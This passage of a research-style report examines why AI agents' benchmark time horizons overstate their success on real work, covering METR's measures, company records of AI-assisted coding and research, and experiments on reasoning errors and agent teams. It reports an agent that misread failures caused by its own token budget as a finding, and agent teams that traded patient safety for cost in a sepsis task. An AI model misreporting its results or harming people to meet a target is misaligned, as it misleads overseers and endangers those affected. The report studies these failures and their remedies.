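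METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's daily work. The eight hours are how long the task would take a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who knows little about the project. An experienced employee might do the same work in one hour, because the employee remembers why the code looks as it does and whom to ask about it. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. They also did worse when people judged the whole result than when a program graded it, as the maintainers' reviews of code showed.

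In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons measured on work inside AI companies are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's tests. METR has never claimed that its tasks represent all such work, so the criticism applies mainly to forecasts that assume they do.

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for many employers. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, which may be right, but the length of the 99 percent horizon is very uncertain. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, the constant-risk model implies a 99 percent horizon of about nine minutes, while METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 implies three minutes. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond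 what the models were fitted to describe, and neither would justify leaving an agent alone with a ten-hour task that must not fail.

### Length and difficulty outside software

Time horizons make sense only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In 2025, METR checked for this pattern using published results from nine other benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28 percent.

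Task length was a good guide to difficulty in competitive programming. Horizons for software, maths contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes at the time. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. Those levels are now out of date, but the gap still shows how misleading it would have been to apply a software horizon to other office work.

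Length was a poor guide to difficulty in questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. METR suspected that the long videos contained irrelevant footage, so it checked another benchmark that records how much footage each question requires. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still barely changed with the amount required.

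METR's explanation fits the chain model. A longer programming task usually adds steps that have to go right, but a longer film does not, because a question about an hour-long film may still require only two or three facts. Price, like video length, was a poor predictor of performance. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive ones.

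The strongest evidence against using task length as a general measure comes from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's freelance projects by how long professionals had taken to complete them and found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer.

If METR's average slope applied to these projects, an agent that succeeded on 10 percent of 40-hour projects would succeed on about 45 percent of four-hour ones. Success rates are still low and freelancers' records of their hours may be inaccurate, which makes a real relationship harder to detect, but these problems are unlikely to hide one that large.

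The center's explanation is that the kind of work matters more than its length. Transcribing a piece of music or testing a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person but require abilities that current agents lack. Some digital art and coding would take a person hours, but agents can finish it in minutes.

Length might still matter within each kind of work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 percent of short coding projects and 40 percent of long ones, and on 10 percent of short animation projects and 5 percent of long ones. If coding makes up a fifth of the short projects and half of the long ones, the agent's overall success rate is 20 percent on short projects and 22.5 percent on long ones. Longer projects are harder in both fields, but the overall rate is higher for long projects because more of them are coding. The center has not published a breakdown that would show whether this is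 happening.

Nguyen and Fithian cite another 2026 study, by Mertens and colleagues, which also found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of paid work. So the weak relationship is probably not limited to freelance design projects. A company with varied work would do better to measure success separately for each kind of task, and to use length only where its own results show that longer tasks are harder. Where longer tasks are not harder, METR itself suggests that a plain success rate may be more informative than a time horizon.

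## Records from workplaces that use AI

Companies can also measure how well AI does the work their staff need done. Their records cover real tasks and real standards, over periods long enough for people to learn the tools and for managers to reorganize the work. But AI isn't assigned at random, because employees choose whether to use it and which tasks to give it. New models also come out, teams grow and managers set new targets while the records are being collected.

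Developers' choices about whether to use AI can bias comparisons between users and non-users in either direction. In an analysis of more than 30 million code contributions on GitHub, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI most, so comparing users with non-users would make AI look worse than it is. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found the opposite pattern at a software company, where early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI.

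### Twice as many code changes at one company

In June 2025 that company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code). He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

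To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes in the output of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. By this method, AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI, for example through automated reviewers. He and colleagues therefore put the total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09.

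Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, designed for cases where people adopt at different times, gave average effects of adoption of only 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the usual level. The researchers reasonably argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause.

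The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but only weak evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to maintain.

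The company's volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but its pool of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Pull requests that received | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

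A pull request merged in 2026 had therefore passed a different check from one merged in 2024. If the new check is as good as the old one, the company removed a bottleneck, but if it is worse, some of the doubling came from a lower standard. The rate of reverted changes can't show which happened, because people revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault.

More automation also goes with less human review in open-source AI projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with AI itself. The review rate for contributors the paper calls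 "fleet operators" fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use.

The company was close to an ideal setting for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. The estimated increase in older repositories was 12 percent and could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial, on mature open-source projects, found that AI slowed developers down.

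### From code to users

Merged code must go through more steps before it becomes software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed those steps with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers over time. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

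The increase was much smaller further along. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, while app downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Since commits were 2.8 times as high and releases 1.3 times, the number of releases per commit fell by more than half. (LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives 741 percent more code and 20 percent more releases, an even steeper drop.)

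Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, much as in O-ring production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity, giving both inputs equal importance, is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work AI speeds up and H is the human work around it. If A rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. If A became infinite, output would rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the observed increase in releases.

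The same pattern could have other causes. Agents may commit their work more often than people do, which would raise the number of commits without adding code. Developers may also use AI for small projects they never meant to release. Some of the new code may have reached users only after the study ended.

A shortage of reviewers and a shortage of demand should have different effects. If reviewers are the bottleneck, finished code waits in a queue. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. If demand is too low, developers release software that few people open. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in total usage, which is consistent with weak demand. The new apps could also have been poor, or good but drawing users away from older apps, since people have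 limited time for apps. Neither study directly measures coordination, such as the time a developer spends waiting for another team's decision.

### How often agents finish researchers' tasks

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier read sessions in which OpenAI's researchers had given tasks to agents, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates had generally risen since January, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

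A second post, which OpenAI published in November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in. The figures are in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

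AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

With differences that large, the average success rate could rise just because researchers delegate different tasks. If these were the only two kinds of task, and checks on training runs went from none of the work to 39 percent of it, the success rate would rise from 25 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better models and better choices about what to delegate probably both contributed.

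The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If the November figures do the same and 30 percent of outcomes were unclear, the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks could be from 32 to 62 percent.

OpenAI's records of activity are easier to collect but less informative. By October, its agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before, according to The Rundown AI. Researchers also ran more experiments, but the company had more computing power. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement but credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with helping to find key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

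Google DeepMind's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes similarly uneven progress. It concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research while people remain involved, but that the research is not accelerating significantly from end to end.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to criticize time horizons as a guide to real work. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

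One can roughly check OpenAI's figure by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates in each column of the table, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80 percent is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the low figure is not an arithmetic error, but it lies far outside the range of the two groups. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80 percent horizon barely moved. Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecast therefore depends on using the 80 percent horizon.

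The benchmark figure is also an estimate, because Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours instead of using horizons that METR had measured. His result, 26.7 hours, is about the same as the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November, but theirs was for 50 percent success. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long, it would be 5.4 hours, which is 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI instead of 133 times. At 50 percent success, METR's 27 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's 2.2.

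The hours may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's own researchers would take, its times will be shorter for the same work. If researchers who know the code are five times as fast as newcomers, the twelvefold gap shrinks to about 2.4 times.

Naam lists three objections from critics. The first, that the Epoch index might not be the right measure, is a good one for the reason just given. The second is that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and the following two figures do not measure task length. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. However, "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.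 According to The Rundown AI, METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this.

The third objection is that researchers sometimes ask for impossible things, such as making a bad idea work, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the fitted 80 percent horizon. If 15 percent of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible whatever their length, the horizon on the remaining tasks would be 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30 percent were impossible, it would be 77 minutes.

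None of these adjustments alone removes the gap, but several together could remove most of it. Some gap is consistent with METR's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable work differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's ratios are good evidence against applying a benchmark horizon directly to a company's work, but they don't reliably show how much shorter the horizon for that work would be.

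### Adding time for the gaps

Some forecasters tried to allow for this problem in advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. Its timeline is based partly on a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which is meant to predict when a company will have a superhuman coder. This is an AI system that does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best engineer, works faster, and is cheap enough to run many copies of.

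The forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a METR suite of research engineering tasks with clear numerical scores. They then added time for what the suite leaves out. Agents would have to handle longer tasks and larger code bases, work without ready-made feedback, keep several connected projects going and learn a particular company's systems. They would also have to become fast and cheap enough, and the forecasters added an allowance for gaps nobody had thought of. In outline,

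date of superhuman coder = date the suite is saturated + gap 1 + gap 2 + …

They shortened the later gaps to allow for AI speeding up the research itself.

Adding the gaps gives the right delay only if each gap is the extra time needed after the earlier ones have closed. Suppose that, after the benchmark is saturated, handling large code bases would take nine months and working without feedback would take six. If developers work on both at once and neither depends on the other, the delay is nine months, rather than the fifteen that adding them would give. Leaving out a slow gap makes the forecast too early, and nobody can infer a gap's length from the benchmark score.

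The scenario puts the superhuman coder in early 2027, which has not yet passed. The reason for adding gaps has held up well. Models do well on METR's coding tasks, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them. How long the gaps will take to close is still unknown.

By Naam's measure, the scenario's 80 percent horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The problems with comparing hours apply to these ratios too, but a gap this large makes early 2027 look too soon for work that has to be reliable. The gap counts against the scenario's pace more than against METR's data. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a blog post attacking such short timelines, reports that two of the scenario's authors have said METR's report was not the scenario's main basis. The blogger added a note in 2026 saying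 that the post now looked wrong.

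## Experiments that isolate why the parts fail to combine

Workplace records mix many causes. An experimenter can isolate one by keeping a model's skill on the parts fixed and changing one feature of how it has to combine them.

A simpler method leaves the job alone. Researchers ask a model each part of a question separately, keep the questions on which it got every part right, and then ask the whole question. They measure

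gap = P(whole wrong | every part right).

A small gap may not mean much, because a model that answered a part correctly once might get it wrong the next time. A model that repeats each of two correct answers 95 percent of the time would fail about 10 percent of the whole questions (1 − 0.95²) even if it combined its answers perfectly.

### Combining known facts

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that Press and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models encyclopedic questions that required two facts, of the kind "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and that the models consistently failed questions whose parts they could answer. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022.

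In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, correctly answered both halves of all 20 questions when asked separately, but only 12 of the 20 whole questions. A typical mistake was to stop halfway, for example by giving Denmark as the capital of Hamlet's country.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, or adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result.

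| Change | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest Llama 3 | 72% | 39% |
| Smallest to largest OLMo 2 | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but the benefit shrank with size, and the gap did not narrow between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning helped OpenAI's model much more than DeepSeek's, but OpenAI's reasoning model, o4-mini, may differ from GPT-4o in other, unpublished ways.

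Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested a small Llama 3 model on 18 tasks. Across tasks, the share of examples on which it got every part right had no correlation with the share on which it also got the whole right (r² = 0.00), so its scores on the parts did not help predict which whole tasks it could do.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models combine facts from memory with how well they combine facts given in the prompt. It turned reasoning off and used only facts that each model had already recalled correctly. Models combined two facts from memory 37 to 64 percent of the time. When the prompt contained the facts, mixed in with 16 irrelevant chains, they succeeded every time. The models could therefore follow a chain of two facts, but had difficulty using one remembered fact to look up another. They also struggled with longer chains, even when the prompt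 contained the facts. With six facts, the best model succeeded 29 percent of the time.

The difficulty may arise because a language model processes text through a fixed series of layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that lower layers find the intermediate answer and upper layers use it to retrieve the second fact. But according to research cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the upper layers often fail to use an intermediate answer the model has already found. If the model writes that answer down, it can process it as input starting from the first layer, which would explain why written reasoning helps.

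Models have also become better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt found that GPT-4 immediately gave the correct answer to 9.7 percent of two-fact questions. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 46 percent, and for 60 percent when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no useful information, so the gain seems to come from the extra computation alone. Greenblatt warns that Gemini may occasionally have used hidden reasoning, which would inflate its results.

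Reasoning does not remove all of these failures. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to combine evidence from several documents, they still produced reasoning chains that were only partly correct, sometimes with the right number of steps. Both models are now old. For current users, the compositionality gap matters most when a model has to answer immediately.

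### Calculations with many steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied longer chains, including multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers broke each calculation into small steps and compared these with the models' working. They distinguished local errors, in which a model does a step wrongly on correct inputs, from propagation errors, in which it does a step correctly on wrong inputs.

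Propagation errors were usually more common, and Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could do single steps but could not combine them. That doesn't follow, because occasional mistakes on single steps would produce the same pattern. If a model makes a mistake at the third step of a ten-step chain and does everything else correctly, it makes one local error and seven propagation errors.

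The training experiment in "Faith and Fate" is better evidence. It trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems until the model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised. The model failed almost completely on larger problems, even when its training had included the worked steps. Larger problems just need more of the same single-digit products and carries, so the model had learned to use those operations only in familiar arrangements.

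Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that errors must overwhelm long calculations. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and let c be the chance that a wrong one gets back on track. The probability of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁),

which approaches c / (c + ε) as the calculation gets longer. If ε is 1 percent and c is 0.1 percent, the limit is about 9 percent. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because a model would recover only by luck. But if a model looks for its mistakes and has a 4 percent chance of correcting a wrong calculation at each step, the limit is 80 percent. The argument therefore shows that long calculations usually fail without repair, whoever does them, and it leaves open whether language models can learn to repair.

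The training method matters too. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared two models on multi-digit multiplication. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained on written steps that were gradually removed. Only the second learned to combine information from distant digits, as multiplication requires. This counts against Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that the weakness might be inherent in transformers.

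### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a long task when given the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Finishing 15 turns without a mistake half of the time requires an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn (0.5^(1/15)), so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen soon after the first turn.

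As a job goes on, the record of earlier turns gets longer and fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record. When they made every earlier answer correct, any remaining drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. When they planted errors instead, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, and it was lower still when they planted more. They call this self-conditioning. It happens possibly because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

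Larger models solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but still got worse when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve self-conditioning, but deleting earlier turns reduced it.

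Self-conditioning makes a flawed job worse, but it cannot lower the chance of a flawless one, because the record contains no mistakes until the first one occurs. Qwen3-32B's early failures must therefore have had another cause, such as length. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 percent afterwards. It finishes 61 percent of fifty-step jobs without an error, the same as a model that always errs on 1 percent. But it averages 0.92 errors per job instead of 0.50, and its failed jobs average 2.3 errors instead of 1.3. This matters to a client who can tolerate one small fault, or who has to pay somebody to fix every fault.

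Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary without it. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about one in 540. At those rates, both would score almost perfectly on a test with a few dozen steps.

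Reasoning may protect less against earlier mistakes in real work. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why mistakes in those answers did no harm. A programmer cannot ignore last week's code when today's code has to work with it. The experiment also left out choosing a plan and dealing with surprises, so success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long jobs.

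### Failing to notice a fault

In the fifty-step example, an expert who made more errors than a machine still did better by repairing most of them. Surgical patients can survive a complication if somebody notices it in time. An agent also has to notice that something is wrong, and then work out that its own earlier decision caused it.

Hong and colleagues describe a failure of the second kind from October 2026. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. The budget was too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

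GPT-6 Astra detected the missing answers but did not connect them with the budget it had chosen. A data-analysis test that used results from a sound experiment would not have exposed this mistake. Repeating a few failed runs with a larger budget would probably have revealed why the answers were missing.

This is a single case, and nobody varied the conditions, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes or whether GPT-6 Astra would have been more suspicious of someone else's experiment. Researchers could find out by planting the same fault in half of a set of experiments and telling some of the agents that a colleague designed the experiments.

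One remedy is to have a separate critic review the work, which helped agents with freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's tests. A critic helps less if it shares the worker's blind spots. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's jobs contain a serious error, and a critic catches 60 percent of errors, all of which the agent then fixes. Then 8 percent of jobs remain faulty. But if half of the errors come from a misconception the critic shares, and it catches none of those and 60 percent of the rest, 14 percent remain faulty.

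*MASTraceBench* (2026) compared several ways of having agents debate or revise one another's proposals. Weak agents often moved towards the strongest initial proposal, but the discussion rarely produced a better one. Debate may therefore help agents adopt a good answer that one of them already has, but it is a poor way to find a new one.

Discussion can also lead agents to abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority gave in. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

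### Why teams of agents fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues collected failures of this kind and sorted them into a widely used list. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) summarises the list in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. Entries include ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.

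The list comes from transcripts of agents at work. A transcript can show that one agent ignored another's message, but not whether the job would have succeeded if the agent had acted on the message. The agent might have failed for an unrelated reason, or the message might have been wrong.

Readers of transcripts also miss many failures. *MASIF* (2026) used an AI model to label failures in 1,828 transcripts, more than half of them from Cemri and colleagues' collection. Two people checked 45 of the transcripts and found 21 failures that the model had missed, only five of which both people found. If each person found 13 and they worked independently, a standard estimate of how many failures the model missed in those 45 transcripts would be 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34. The model and both people would then have missed about 13 more.

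How common each failure is also depends on how the team is set up. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the failures Cemri and colleagues list, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private record. Other failures then appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

### Naming somebody responsible

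Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same model each job twice, first alone and then as a team, rather than relying only on transcripts. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each of whom wrote one part of a program. In one job, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445.

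Teams tended to choose savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, or 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How well a model worked as a team on one job was therefore a poor guide to how well it would do so on another.

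A hospital that cared mainly about cost might have preferred the team's program, so a lower safety score does not necessarily mean a worse program. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows what the model does when given the whole problem.

Their explanation is diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent did each of three things: test the whole program, discover that it was harming patients, and try to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. The table shows how much each arrangement improved the sepsis program's safety over an ordinary team, averaged across models. It also shows how much of that improvement remained after statistically adjusting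 for the three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Improvement (points) | Remaining after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. This figure is probably less reliable than it looks, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's results and might have been more likely to report attempted repairs when the result was good. Requiring a quotation for each label limits this problem but does not remove it. On the news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

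The changes to the teams are stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled them. It made a difference to appoint one of the eight coders as safety lead, with the job of making the whole program safe and permission to change any file. Reminding agents about safety was evidently not enough, since telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it did not close the gap on the sepsis job, and neither did adding reviewers, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

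The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it helped by making each coder more cautious. The lead and document together were the most reliable remedy in both jobs, though they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. An independent ethics lead also helped a team of Opus 4.1 agents write consulting proposals. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

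Another remedy is to give the whole job to one agent. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that the advantage of teams of agents over single agents shrank as models improved, while teams used 4 to 220 times as many input tokens. A team still makes sense when a job is too large for one agent or when speed matters more than cost.

### Matching causes to evidence

The evidence for these causes is uneven. Experiments support self-conditioning, the benefit of a safety lead, and the difficulty of combining remembered facts. The claim that diffusion of responsibility explains why a safety lead helps rests partly on transcripts. The evidence for the other team failures and for the failure to recognise one's own mistake comes mainly from transcripts and individual cases. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is a poor basis for estimating how much of any gap they cause.

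| Cause | What it looks like in the data | Main evidence | Remedies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty combining remembered facts | Every part is right but the whole is wrong, often because the model gives the intermediate answer | Experiments that moved the facts into the prompt (Detkov and colleagues) | Facts in the prompt worked for short chains; reasoning narrowed the gap |
| Self-conditioning | Accuracy falls after mistakes and recovers when the record is clean | Experiments that planted errors (Sinha and colleagues) | Reasoning worked; deleting earlier turns helped; larger models did not |
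| Not recognising one's own mistake | An early fault appears in the report as a finding | One detailed case (Hong and colleagues) | None on this case; critics helped on other work |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody tests or repairs the whole program | Experiments with different teams, plus transcripts (Srinivasan and colleagues) | A safety lead with a safety document worked best; extra reviewers did not reliably help |
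| Poor communication between agents | Agents ignore messages or fail to ask questions | Transcripts (Cemri and colleagues) | Group chat gave mixed results |
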